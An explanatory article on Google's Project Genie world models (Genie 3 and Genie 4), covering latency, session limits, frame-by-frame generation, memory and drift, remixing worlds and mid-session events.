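Google's figures describe Genie 4 for developers, and there are no equivalent measurements of Genie 3 in the app. Reviewers noticed a delay at launch. Whitwam mentioned "some input lag", Gizmodo reported that users had complained of a laggy experience, and TweakTown's *Gaming stocks tumble after Google shows Project Genie's real-time AI-generated 3D worlds* called the input latency "anything but responsive or smooth". Google acknowledged the delay in its launch post and said on the help page that it was working on the problem.

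The best clue to the cause of the lag is Peters's report in The Verge that it was worse than in cloud gaming, where a conventional game runs in a data centre and the player receives it as video. Poor office Wi-Fi might have contributed, but the lag persisted when Peters moved closer to the router. Cloud gaming also sends key presses over the internet and compresses the picture. Project Genie's main extra step, generating each frame with a world model, therefore probably accounts for much of the difference. However, this was one person's impression on one network, and Peters didn't measure the delay.

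Learn Prompting's *Google Just Unveiled AI-Generated Worlds* adds that characters can be laggy "depending on the complexity of the world". Google's help page doesn't mention complexity. Complex worlds may lag more on a weak connection, possibly because video of a detailed forest is harder to compress than video of an empty snowfield.

Users can shorten only the part of the delay caused by their own network, for instance by using a cable instead of Wi-Fi. Pressing a key briefly and waiting for the character to respond before pressing again may also help.

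### Picture quality when the servers are busy

Google also warns on its help page that streaming quality may drop when server load is high, so a world may look worse at busy times even with a good prompt and a fast connection.

Google doesn't say what it reduces. It could compress the video more heavily, which would make the picture blurred or blocky without affecting the controls. It could also lower the resolution or send fewer frames. A frame with half the width and height of 720p has 230,400 pixels, a quarter of the usual number, and the browser has to stretch them to fill the same space. The only thing the user can do is try again at a quieter time.

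### Why sessions lasted 60 seconds

Shlomi Fruchter gave Bellan two reasons for the limit. The first was that Google wanted to let more people use the app, and each session needs its own chip. A chip running continuously could host 60 one-minute sessions in an hour, but only 20 three-minute sessions.

The second reason was that a longer session would add little to the test. Fruchter said the worlds are interesting, but users can interact with them only so much, and their "dynamism" is somewhat limited.

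Learn Prompting calls the quality of the world the most important reason for the limit. This differs from Fruchter's second point, since a world can become boring while its picture remains perfect. There is good evidence that the picture also gets worse. The help page says that some streams get darker over time, and Google DeepMind warns that details in Genie 4 can drift, which becomes more noticeable the longer a simulation runs. Phoenix Tech's summary of Google DeepMind's developer guidance says the picture is most coherent and objects persist best in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

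Still, a scarcity of chips seems to better explain a limit of exactly one minute, since Google said when it announced Genie 3 that the model could run for longer. Gizmodo also attributed the limit to the processing power a generated world requires.

Google's prices for developers give a sense of the expense. It charges $17.50 per million tokens, which are small units of data, for Genie 4's video. Each frame uses 240 tokens, so a minute of video at 24 frames per second costs about $6.05. Project Genie's subscribers pay a fixed $200 a month, which would buy only about 33 minutes at that price. These prices are for the newer model and aren't the same as Google's costs, but they suggest a reason for Google to keep sessions short when the monthly fee is fixed.

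Google also limits each developer to two, five or ten simultaneous sessions, depending on the payment tier. If a developer's program disconnects, Genie 4 keeps generating video, and Google keeps charging for it, until the program ends the session properly. A fixed time limit prevents an abandoned session from occupying a chip indefinitely.

### How long sessions last now

Google tripled Genie 3's session limit in the November 2026 update. *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives Google's figure as up to three minutes per generation, and AlternativeTo also lists three-minute sessions. At 24 frames per second, that is 4,320 frames instead of 1,440.

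The limit for Genie 4 is less clear. When Google unveiled the model in October, gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reported that the maximum had doubled to roughly two minutes. The November coverage of the app gave a new limit for Genie 3 but none for Genie 4. Phoenix Tech reported a maximum of 120 seconds for developers, which matches the October figure. But in December, Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page still said that the model supported "around a minute of continuous interaction".

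| Model and setting | Session length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 in the app, January to October 2026 | 60 seconds | Google |
| Genie 3 in the app since 18 November 2026 | Up to 3 minutes | overfeed.news |
| Genie 4 as announced in October 2026 | Roughly 2 minutes | gen-ai.news |
| Genie 4 for developers, November 2026 | At most 120 seconds | Google DeepMind, via Phoenix Tech |
| Genie 4 in general, December 2026 | Around a minute | Google DeepMind |

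The one-minute and two-minute figures for Genie 4 are compatible if Google ends a session at two minutes but users can expect the world to hold together well for only one. The advice about the first 45 to 90 seconds supports this reading. Google hasn't confirmed that the app has the same cut-off as the developer version, so with Genie 4 it's safer to see the most important things in the first minute. The progress bar is the best guide to how much time is left.

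Genie 3, the older model, therefore currently allows longer sessions. Google hasn't explained why, but Genie 4 generates sound as well as pictures, which may take more computing power per second. Users may prefer Genie 3 for longer explorations, but they need Genie 4 for sound.

Genie 3 also gained "world chaining" in November, according to AlternativeTo. Linking several worlds should allow a journey longer than three minutes, although each world probably still has its own time limit.

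## How the world is generated as the user moves

Genie 3 generates the world one frame at a time, and each new frame depends on the ones before it. Computer scientists call this autoregressive generation. In bdtechtube's *DeepMind reveals Genie 3, a world model that could be the key* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, Fruchter explains that the model has to use what it generated earlier to determine what happens next. He calls this "a key part of the architecture".

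### The basic loop

The same steps repeat for every frame:

1. The model takes in the starting prompt or image, the frames so far, and the key the user is pressing now.
2. It generates the next frame.
3. The app shows that frame to the user, and the frame joins the history that the model works from.
4. The model starts again with the user's latest key press.

A chatbot also builds its reply piece by piece, but it usually finishes before the user types again. Genie 3 has to respond to new key presses throughout the session.

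In mathematical notation, the general form is:

xₜ ~ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

Here ~ means "is drawn from", p is a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". So the model draws the next frame from all the frames that could follow, given the earlier frames, the user's actions and the starting prompt. DeepMind hasn't published a formula for Genie 3, but this one matches its description of the model.

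| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the alpine meadow |
|---|---|---|
| t | The number of the current frame | 241, just after the first ten seconds |
| xₜ | The frame the model is about to generate | The next view of the meadow |
| x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ | All the earlier frames | Frames 1 to 240 |
| aₜ | The user's action for this frame | The left arrow key |
| a₁, …, aₜ | All the actions so far, including the current one | Ten seconds of standing still, then the left arrow |
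| c | What the user supplied before the session | The descriptions of the meadow and the dog, and the preview image |

Pressing nothing also counts as an action. Google DeepMind says it recorded its Genie 4 demonstrations with a keyboard and mouse, so that model can also take mouse movements as actions. Project Genie's help page, however, lists only keys.

The formula includes actions only up to aₜ because the user hasn't pressed any later keys yet. It also gives probabilities instead of a single answer. "A log cabin" doesn't mention curtains, so the model could generate the cabin with or without them. Once a frame shows curtains, they are part of the history, and later frames should have them too. When a user revisits a world, c stays the same but the model generates new frames, so the second cabin may have no curtains.

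In *Genie 2*, the announcement of Genie 3's predecessor, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the actions by starting several videos from the same frame and having a person press different keys in each. The resulting videos differed. They also point out that the model has to infer what the keys control. In a picture of a robot in the woods, the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees or the clouds, but nothing in the picture marks the robot as the thing that moves.

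### A left turn, frame by frame

Suppose the user explores the meadow in first person and has stood still for ten seconds, or 240 frames, with the cabin in the middle of the picture. The user then holds down the left arrow key. At the turning speed in the earlier example, 90 degrees a second, each frame shifts the scenery to the right by about 53 pixels. (This leaves out the delay between the key press and the picture.)

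Most of frame 241 looks like frame 240 moved slightly to the right, but the left edge has a strip about 53 pixels wide that no earlier frame has shown. The model has to generate this strip from the description of the meadow, the colour of the grass, and the mountain ridge that ran off the edge of frame 240. It might put part of a pine trunk there.

In frame 242 the scenery shifts again. The piece of trunk is now in the history, so the model has to continue the same tree as it fills another new strip, perhaps with the rest of the trunk and some branches. Rivas and colleagues are describing this process when they write that Genie 3 "generates the path ahead in real time".

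By frame 252, the middle of the cabin has reached the right edge of the picture. By frame 264, after a full second, none of the original view is left. If the user now lets go of the key, the camera stops, but the wildflowers should keep swaying, because the model predicts what happens in the meadow as well as where the camera points.

Then the user presses the right arrow key, and the cabin should come back into view within about half a second. Frame 264 shows no part of it. A model that received only the latest frame and the prompt could still generate a log cabin, since the prompt mentions one, but it couldn't match the door, windows or curtains to the earlier ones.

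### Consistency without a stored map

Oasis, an earlier world model that imitated *Minecraft*, generated each frame from the previous one, according to Willison's blog post *Genie 2* (2024). The companies Decart and Etched released it in autumn 2024. Whenever players looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost their location and created a new world, probably because a picture of blue sky contains no information about the village below.

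Genie 3 can draw on a much longer history. When a user returns to the cabin after a minute, it last appeared 1,440 frames earlier. Those frames contain about 1.3 billion pixels, only some of which show the cabin. The model has about 42 milliseconds per new frame to use the relevant ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say only that this computation happens "multiple times per second", and that the history the model has to take into account grows during a session.

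DeepMind hasn't explained how Genie 3 finds the relevant information. Its two predecessors used transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which weights each earlier piece of data by its relevance to the piece the network is working on. When the camera turns back towards the cabin, attention would give much more weight to frames that show the cabin than to frames of the pine trees.

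Attention over a long history takes a lot of computation. If each new frame had to be compared with every earlier one, a 60-second session would involve about 1 million comparisons, and a three-minute session would involve about 9.3 million, nine times as many. A model can avoid this growth by ignoring frames older than a fixed age, but it then can't use anything the user saw before that.

Genie 3's memory does seem to have such a limit. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that its worlds stay mostly consistent for several minutes, but that its visual memory lasts about one minute. Google DeepMind later wrote on its page about the model that Genie 3 can recall changes from specific interactions for up to a minute. If the dog knocks over a bucket, for example, the bucket should still be on its side when the user returns 40 seconds later.

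The two figures measure overall coherence and memory of detail separately. A world can keep the same style, weather and kind of landscape for three minutes even though details from two minutes earlier have been lost. A user who returns to the cabin after 90 seconds may well find a cabin there, because the prompt calls for one and the surroundings suggest it, but its windows might be in different places.

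The limit on the model's memory hardly mattered when Project Genie launched, because a 60-second session was no longer than the memory. Genie 3 sessions can now last three minutes, but Google hasn't said whether the November upgrade also lengthened the memory. If it didn't, the model can draw on only the last minute by the end of a three-minute session.

Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But DeepMind had said that Genie 3's worlds were consistent for several minutes, so "double" makes sense only if Gangwar is comparing Genie 4 with Genie 3's one-minute memory or the app's original time limit.

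Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency "an emergent capability", meaning it came from training and not from a component that engineers built for the purpose. As evidence they show three frames of a ruined Greek temple, taken at the start of a session and after 20 and 40 seconds. The trees to the left of the building look the same throughout, although they go in and out of view. This is one example that DeepMind chose, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

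Methods that build explicit 3D geometry solve the problem differently. A NeRF (neural radiance field) is a neural network that represents a single scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. A program then combines these values along each line of sight to calculate each pixel's colour. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape and colour, and projects them onto the screen to draw the picture.

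In both cases the computer builds the scene first and then calculates views of it. The data for a cabin remains stored when the camera turns away, so the same cabin appears when the camera turns back, whether a minute or a year later. Genie 3's only record of a cabin is what the model retains from earlier frames.

A game engine stores more than a static 3D scene does, including facts that no picture shows. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a locked door. The engine keeps a record that the door is locked, so it stays locked after the player walks away, until something changes that record. A locked door and an unlocked one can look identical, so a model that works from pictures may have nothing in its history that shows whether the user left the door locked.

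Genie may still have some kind of internal map. Neural networks can develop representations that nobody designed, and these might include something like the layout of a place. Popular AI argues that Genie 4's mistakes with objects don't prove that it lacks a spatial representation, because too little about its internal workings is public. According to DeepMind, Genie 3 differs from the other methods in that it doesn't depend on an explicit 3D model.

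### What Google DeepMind has published about Genie 3

DeepMind has described in some detail what Genie 3 does but has published very little about how it is built. Apart from the resolution and frame rate, the public facts are mostly that the model is autoregressive, refers back to earlier frames, and has a visual memory of about a minute. The abstract of Parker-Holder and Fruchter's NeurIPS 2025 keynote lists the model's capabilities but does not describe its architecture.

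The missing information includes the model's number of parameters (the values a network learns in training), its type of network, and how it compresses frames and retrieves old ones. Google has described the training video only in general terms. The computing power the model needs is also unknown. Whitwam (2025), in *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*, reported that DeepMind gave no specifics about it.

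DeepMind was more open about Genie 2. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe it as an "autoregressive latent diffusion model", and each part of that phrase refers to a step in the process:

- An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, turns each frame into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent frame. The model works with these because they take much less computation than full pictures.
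- A large transformer predicts the next latent frame from the earlier ones and the user's action. During training, a causal mask prevents it from using any frame that comes later, just as a language model can't use words that it has yet to write.
- The prediction works by diffusion, which means that the model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a clear result remains.
- The autoencoder turns the finished latent frame back into a picture.

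Genie 2 also uses classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the controls more closely. In the usual version, the model makes one prediction with the user's action and another without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. If the left arrow key makes the scenery shift slightly to the right, guidance makes the shift more definite.

Genie 3 may well use some of the same methods as its predecessor, since much of the same team developed it only eight months later. But DeepMind hasn't confirmed this, and speed and memory improved so much that the design may have changed considerably.

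### How the first Genie learned controls from video

The original Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in early 2024, is the only Genie model with a full scientific paper. *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (Bruce, Dennis, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model could learn the rules of interactive environments from video alone.

The researchers wanted a model that responds to controls, but internet videos don't record which buttons the player pressed. They collected public videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a flat scene, and filtered them for quality. This left 6.8 million clips of 16 seconds each, or about 30,000 hours. The clips were 160 by 90 pixels at 10 frames per second, far below Project Genie's resolution and frame rate.

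The first of Genie's three components is a video tokenizer, which converts frames into tokens, much as a language model's tokenizer splits text into pieces. Each token represents a small patch of the frame and comes from a fixed set of 1,024, so the model can predict frames by choosing tokens from that set.

The second component, the latent action model, learns the controls. Its encoder receives the earlier frames and the next one, and describes what changed by choosing one of only eight codes. Its decoder receives only the earlier frames and that code, and reconstructs the next frame.

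A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so training favours codes that give the decoder the most useful information it can't work out from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is usually what the player did. If the character is standing on a ledge, the decoder can predict the ledge and the background, but not whether the character will step left, step right or jump. The codes therefore come to represent moves like these without anyone labelling them.

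The third component, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and the action codes. It has about 10.1 billion of Genie's nearly 11 billion parameters.

The encoder is no longer used after training, because it needs the next frame, which doesn't exist until the model generates it. Instead, the user supplies the code by pressing one of eight buttons. The user has to try the buttons to learn what they do, but a button that makes one character jump tends to make others jump too.

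Bruce and colleagues acknowledged that their model could use only 16 frames of history, or 1.6 seconds of video, and generated about one frame per second. Genie 3 generates about 24 frames per second, each with 64 times as many pixels.

It isn't clear how much of this method Project Genie still uses. The keys in the app have fixed meanings from the start, so DeepMind must have linked W to moving and the spacebar to jumping. It could have used recordings that include the player's key presses, or matched keys to actions the model had already learned from unlabelled video. Genie 2 already accepted ordinary keyboard and mouse actions, but DeepMind didn't explain in its announcement where the action data came from.

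### How similar models generate frames fast enough

A model that takes a second to generate a frame is too slow for live exploration at 24 frames per second. Other developers have published ways to generate frames fast enough. These are useful for comparison, but DeepMind hasn't said that Genie 3 uses any of them.

One approach is to take fewer steps. A diffusion model traditionally removes noise in dozens of steps, each of which requires running the whole network. At 24 frames per second, a model that needs 50 steps has less than a millisecond for each, while one that needs four has at most about 10 milliseconds for each. Researchers reduce the number of steps through distillation, training a second model to produce in a few steps roughly what the first produces in many.

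Distillation usually reduces quality somewhat. Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that people could play a distilled version of Genie 2 in real time "with a reduction in quality". The videos in DeepMind's announcement came from the slower, undistilled model. Their account is the closest thing to direct evidence of how the Genie series became fast enough for Project Genie, though it concerns the previous model.

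Another approach is to avoid repeating calculations. When a transformer processes a frame, it produces sets of numbers, called keys and values, that later frames use in attention. Because of the causal mask, later frames can't change these numbers, so the computer can store them in a cache and reuse them. To generate frame 1,001, the model then has to process only the new frame, using the stored numbers, instead of processing the previous 1,000 frames again.

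*Self Forcing* by Huang, Li, He and colleagues (2025) combines both approaches. Their model generates video from text in four denoising steps and reuses cached calculations, reaching about 17 frames per second on a single high-end graphics processor. To keep the cache from growing without limit, they also tested a rolling version that discards the oldest entries as it adds new ones. This keeps the amount of computation per frame steady, but the model can no longer use the entries for the cabin once they are discarded. A rolling cache that holds a minute of video would produce a memory of about one minute, like Genie 3's, though other designs could have the same effect.

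That model has no keyboard controls. *Matrix-Game 2.0* (2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, applied the same training method to a world model that people steer with a keyboard and mouse, and reported 25 frames per second. Unlike the original Genie, this model was trained on video that its developers produced themselves, about 1,200 hours from *Grand Theft Auto V* and the game engine Unreal, with the actions recorded along with the pictures. Skywork AI released the model openly, so anyone can examine how it works, which isn't possible with Genie 3.

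Some fast models also generate several frames together, which is more efficient but delays the response to the controls. If a model generated 12 frames at a time and played them at 24 frames per second, a key press that just missed the start of one group would have no effect for half a second. DeepMind describes Genie 3 as working frame by frame, which avoids this delay.

### Why small errors grow

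The model generated frames x₁ to xₜ₋₁ in the formula. If one of them contains a mistake, the model generates the next frame as if the mistake were part of the world.

Small errors can build up quickly from frame to frame. If each frame were 0.1% darker than the one before, a difference nobody would notice, the picture would have only about 24% of its original brightness after one minute, or 1,440 frames (0.999^1,440 ≈ 0.24). If each frame were only 0.01% darker, the picture would keep about 87% of its brightness after one minute and 65% after three.

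Many errors cancel out because they go in different directions. For example, a frame that is slightly too dark may be followed by one that is slightly too bright. Errors that go in the same direction every time do more harm because they add up. The gradual darkening that Google describes on its help page looks like one of these, although Google hasn't explained the cause.

Objects can change in the same way. If a window comes out a little wider in one frame, nothing marks the earlier width as correct, and the wider window becomes the starting point for the next frame. A long memory may help, since the model can also refer to older frames, which contain fewer accumulated errors. A NeRF or a splat scene doesn't have this problem, because it calculates every view from the same stored data.

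A model that generates a whole clip at once can also adjust the beginning and end together until they match, but Genie 3 can't correct a frame that the user has already seen.

Training the model only on real video makes the problem worse, because the model learns to continue from clean frames but has to continue from its own slightly flawed ones during a session. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

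Valevski, Leviathan, Arar and colleagues, including Fruchter, showed this effect in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) with GameNGen, a model that simulates the 1993 game *Doom*. In one test the player stood still, so the picture ideally should not have changed, but it deteriorated rapidly after 20 to 30 frames. The team then added random noise to the earlier frames during training, so that the model learned to produce a clean frame from an imperfect history. After this change, the picture no longer deteriorated in the same test.

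*Self Forcing* is named after the more direct remedy it proposes. During training, the model generates each part of a video from its own earlier output, as it must in use, and the training process then assesses the whole video. The model therefore gets practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

DeepMind hasn't said which remedies it used, but the Genie series has improved. Parker-Holder and colleagues said Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Genie 2 often began to hallucinate well before a minute had passed, while Genie 3 could run for several minutes before visual artifacts appeared.

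Google DeepMind's page about Genie 3 exaggerates when it says the model's environments "can handle sustained interaction without degrading". The same page says that inaccuracies tend to increase the longer a world runs, which fits better with how autoregressive models work and with the warning on Google's help page.

### What Genie 4 adds to the loop

Genie 4 still generates each moment based on what has already happened and what the user does. It adds sound and help from the Gemini models, but DeepMind has described both only in outline.

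Rivas and Kumar included real-time audio in the November update to Project Genie. Google DeepMind calls the sound "natively generated", meaning that Genie 4 produces it, not a separate program adding sound effects afterwards. Gangwar reports that the model supplies background noise even when the prompt mentions none, and that characters can hold conversations that adapt as the scene changes. According to Google DeepMind, the characters can also speak directly with the user.

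The earlier formula needs only a few changes to describe this. If sₜ is the short piece of sound that accompanies frame t, the general form becomes:

(xₜ, sₜ) ~ p(xₜ, sₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

Picture and sound now depend on the same history. The crunch of dry leaves should come when the dog's paw lands on them and stop when the user stops walking. A soundtrack made in advance couldn't match this timing, because nobody knows beforehand when the user will press W.

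Sound also has to be continuous. At 24 frames per second, each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds, which is shorter than most spoken syllables. If Genie 4 generated sound in pieces of that length, it would have to continue a single word across several pieces, keeping the same voice and matching the speaker's lip movements. DeepMind hasn't said how long the pieces are or how the model keeps them synchronised, and it lists the accuracy of real-time audio among the problems it is still working on.

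Gemini Omni contributes realism, presumably because a video generator has learned a lot about how water flows and how people walk. Gangwar writes that Genie 4 "builds on" Omni. This could mean that DeepMind developed the trained Omni model into one that responds to controls, or that Genie 4 learned from videos that Omni produced. Omni could also run alongside Genie 4 during a session, but that seems less likely because running a second large video model for every frame would make the deadline even harder to meet.

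Google has published few details about Omni, and they don't answer the question. When Google launched Gemini Omni Flash, a version of Omni, in May 2026, The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* noted that the company hadn't disclosed how the model's architecture related to that of Veo 3, its earlier video generator.

Gemini 3.8 Flash works on whole events rather than individual frames. It plans the steps of an event and, according to Popular AI, checks whether each one has been completed. Suppose a user asks for the dog to fetch a stick from the cabin. (The example is invented, but the procedure follows the published descriptions.) Gemini might divide this into three steps: the dog runs to the door, picks up the stick, and carries it back. Gemini checks the frames as Genie 4 generates the run, and moves on to the next step only when the dog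 has reached the door. If the user then asks for a thunderstorm, Gemini can revise the plan so that the dog takes shelter first.

This helps with a weakness of the basic loop. A model that predicts only the next frame can produce a long series of plausible moments that don't build toward anything. For example, a dog might just keep trotting around the cabin. Gemini supplies a goal that lasts for hundreds of frames. In the formula, the fixed prompt c would become a series of instructions, c₁ to cₜ, that can change as the world runs.

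Gemini 3.8 Flash may send its instructions to Genie 4 as text captions. Google DeepMind describes a robotics experiment in which a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while it was generating the simulation. Genie 4 also accepts written requests from users during a session.

Gemini's supervision probably does more to keep events in order than to keep the picture accurate. A model that checks frames could detect that the dog hasn't picked up the stick and repeat the instruction. It is much less likely to detect that a window has become 2% wider, and a text caption would be a clumsy way to correct that. Details in Genie 4 still drift over time, and Google DeepMind says this becomes more noticeable when the user moves around the scene and after several complex edits. Gemini's planning hasn't eliminated drift because Genie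 4 still has to build each moment on the ones it has already generated.

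## Remixing a world and changing it during a session

When a session ends, the model stops generating the world and the user can no longer return to it. The prompts remain, and the user can save a recording. Remixing uses the prompts to make a new world. Since November 2026, users have also been able to change a world during a session.

### What a remix copies

At launch, Rivas and colleagues described remixing as turning existing worlds into "new interpretations, by building on top of their prompts". A remix therefore copies the original world's description, and the model generates a new world from it. If a user remixes the alpine meadow to make it winter, the new world should have snow, a log cabin and three peaks, but the cabin may face another way and the fence may run elsewhere.

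Learn Prompting describes remixing as changing the character, environment or background "while keeping the elements that work". This is right about the prompt but can mislead people about the world. The user can keep the words "log cabin", but the remix will probably lose a detail that wasn't in the prompt, such as the way the sun happened to catch one window. The user's best chance of getting that detail back is to describe it in the new prompt.

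Edits to the preview image pose a similar problem. In the coral reef example, the user opened a sandy channel through the coral with an edit command, so the channel was in the picture but not in the text. Google hasn't explained whether a remix inherits the edited picture. If it inherits only the text, the wall of coral may come back. Adding a sentence such as "A sandy channel runs through the coral" to the text makes the channel more likely to remain.

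A prompt can also be an image. If a world began with a photo of a toy on a desk, a remix that keeps the photo should start with much the same desk, even if the user adds text to turn everything slimy.

### Where a remix can start

At launch, users could start from worlds that Google had chosen for the gallery. The samples from Google Labs include a blue orb that leaves a trail of paint, a manor house with an ever-growing number of rooms, and a wetland where the user looks for foxes with a flashlight. Users could also build on a world from the randomizer, and they can do the same with a surprise world from the "Roll the dice" button, which was added later.

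According to Engadget's launch report, which the technology news site Slashdot quoted, people could also remix worlds that others had generated by writing their own prompts for them. Users can rework their own worlds when a session ends.

Remixing a world has an advantage over writing prompts from scratch because the user has already seen what the existing prompts can produce. But the environment and character descriptions sometimes depend on each other, so changing only one can create a contradiction.

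In Google Labs' sample prompt for a walking cardboard box, the environment and character descriptions refer to each other, so changing only one can create a mismatch. The environment is a wooden workbench, and its description specifies a sharp shadow beneath "the central box". If the user changes only the character, to a rubber ball, the prompt still mentions a box, and the model might put one on the workbench or give the ball a square shadow. The character description also has the box pressing into the wood, which makes no sense if the user moves it to a snowfield.

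The description of the shiba inu specifies a viewpoint like that of a third-person video game, so anyone remixing that world in first person should delete that phrase. It's worth reading both descriptions in full before changing either.

### The choices when the timer ends

As of October, Google's help page listed four options at the end of a session. They keep different things.

| Option | What it does | What it keeps | What it loses |
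|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse your prompts | Starts a new creation with the same prompts | The descriptions, ready to change | The original place |
| Revisit the world | Generates a world again from the same prompts | The descriptions | The original place, although the new one may look similar |
| Download a video | Saves a recording of the session | Everything the user saw, in order | The ability to explore |
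| Create a new world | Starts from nothing | Nothing | The prompts and the place |

"Reuse your prompts" is the natural choice for a remix because it starts a new creation and should let the user change the descriptions first. "Revisit the world" suits someone who liked the idea and wants another minute with it, but the name is a little misleading because the user may arrive somewhere else.

Downloading the video is the only option that preserves the original world exactly as it appeared, but the video shows only what the user looked at. If the user never looked at the back of the cabin, the model may never have generated it.

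The app seems to keep some recordings, since Google tells users who want to report offensive material to open an existing project and hover over the clip. Google doesn't specify how long clips remain available, so users who want to keep a recording should download it before they start another world.

### Why the same prompts can produce a different world

A prompt leaves most of a world undecided. Suppose the description of the reef leaves ten details open, such as whether a starfish sits on the nearest rock, and each is independent and equally likely to go either way. With 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, a second reef would have about a 0.1% chance of matching the first in all ten details. A real reef has far more details, so a complete match would be even less likely.

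As with the cabin's curtains, a revisit begins without the earlier frames, so nothing ties the second reef to the details of the first.

Google says only that the app uses the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the app also reuses the preview image. If it does, the two worlds should look very similar at first and differ mainly once the goldfish swims past the edges of the picture. If the app makes a new preview, even the opening view can change.

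Reusing a seed, the starting value from which programs usually produce random numbers, could make a generated world more repeatable. Some image generators let users enter the same seed again to get the same picture. Project Genie's published instructions include no seed setting, and one would help less with a world than with a picture because the user's key presses also affect each frame. The second world would start to differ as soon as the user pressed a different key. To reproduce the whole session, the user would have to press every key at exactly the same moment as before, and the result would be no better than the video.

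### Two remixes of the coral reef

The goldfish and coral in this example come from McHugh-Johnson's sample prompt, and the rest is hypothetical. In the first remix, the user replaces the coral with bookshelves. In the second, the user keeps the bookshelves but replaces the goldfish with a shark.

| Part of the sketch | Original | First remix | Second remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | An underwater scene with lots of coral. | An underwater scene with lots of tall bookshelves. | Same as the first remix |
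| More about the environment | The water is clear and shallow. Pale sand covers the seabed. It looks like a hand-painted cartoon. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Character | A goldfish. | Unchanged | A shark. |
| More about the character | It swims with quick flicks of its tail. A trail of bubbles follows it. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Viewpoint | Third person | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Edit to the preview | Open a sandy channel through the coral. | Open a sandy path between the bookshelves. | Same as the first remix |

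The edit to the preview has to change along with the environment, because there is no longer any coral to clear away. In all three worlds, the edit gives the character somewhere to swim.

Suppose the goldfish swims easily through the reef and then between the bookshelves, but in the second remix the shark keeps getting stuck. The shelves were there before, so the user has good reason to suspect the shark. It may be too big for the path, in which case a wider path or a smaller shark might solve the problem.

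If the user had gone straight from a goldfish in the coral to a shark in the library, there would be more possible explanations. The path might be too narrow for any character, or the model might handle bookshelves badly. The user would probably have to go back and try the goldfish in the library anyway.

Changing one thing at a time doesn't remove the effect of chance. Suppose the original prompts produce the trail of bubbles in 70% of worlds, and the first remix doesn't have it. The bookshelves may not be the cause, because 30% of the original worlds would have had no bubbles either. If three library worlds in a row have no bubbles, chance is a much less likely explanation, because without any effect from the bookshelves this would happen only 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027).

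"Revisit the world" is most useful here. By revisiting the original reef two or three times, the user can see how much it varies when the prompts stay the same. If every version looks hand-painted but only some have bubbles, the sentence about style is working reliably and the one about bubbles isn't.

The choice of model also affects the result. Someone who makes the reef with Genie 3 and the library with Genie 4 has changed both the model and the prompt, even if the prompts differ by only one word.

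### Changing a world while it runs

A remix can't bring rain to a meadow that the user is already exploring, but promptable events can.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented text-prompted events in August 2025 as a more expressive form of interaction than steering. The keys move the character, while a text request can change the weather or introduce new objects and characters. Maginative's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Builds Interactive Worlds from a Text Prompt* gives the example of someone skiing down a mountain who types "add a herd of deer". In Google DeepMind's own demonstration, readers chose a setting and an event from prepared options, then watched Genie 3 create the event. This showed what events could look like, but not how well the model would handle requests that users wrote themselves.

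An event adds new text to an existing world, so the model can continue from the frames it has already generated, while a remix starts with changed prompts and no earlier frames. If a user requests a thunderstorm in the meadow, the rain should fall on the same cabin, whereas a stormy remix of the meadow would have a new cabin.

Some requests probably fit the earlier frames better than others. A herd of deer can run onto a ski slope without contradicting those frames, but turning the slope into a desert means the model has to abandon most of what it was keeping consistent.

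Events are also useful for training AI agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that events widen the range of "what if" scenarios from which agents can learn to handle the unexpected, and they made the same point about counterfactuals in the abstract of their NeurIPS keynote. For example, a delivery robot could be practising on a dry street when it suddenly starts to snow. A remix might change the street as well as the weather, so if the robot fell over, its developers couldn't be sure which change caused the fall.

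Parker-Holder and Fruchter also pointed out a limitation, which is that the agent doesn't necessarily perform the event itself. If the user types "the cabin door opens", the door may open without the dog touching it. Events can therefore make many more things happen than the keys can, but they don't necessarily give the character new abilities.

### From the January prototype to the November update

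Project Genie opened in January 2026 without promptable events, which are new prompts entered while a world is running. Rivas and colleagues didn't explain why, but checking these prompts may have been part of the difficulty. The app can check an ordinary prompt before a world starts, but it has to check an event prompt quickly enough not to delay the video, and then check what the prompt produces.

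Until November, users had to make such changes before they started exploring. For example, Learn Prompting's reviewer, who made a world for flying around Chicago in a blizzard, made the weather changes after sketching the world and before starting to fly.

The November update added events to both models. AlternativeTo lists "real-time events" among the additions to Genie 3. For Genie 4, Google's announcement, which らぼまる quotes in English, says users can "prompt mid-session to change the world" they created.

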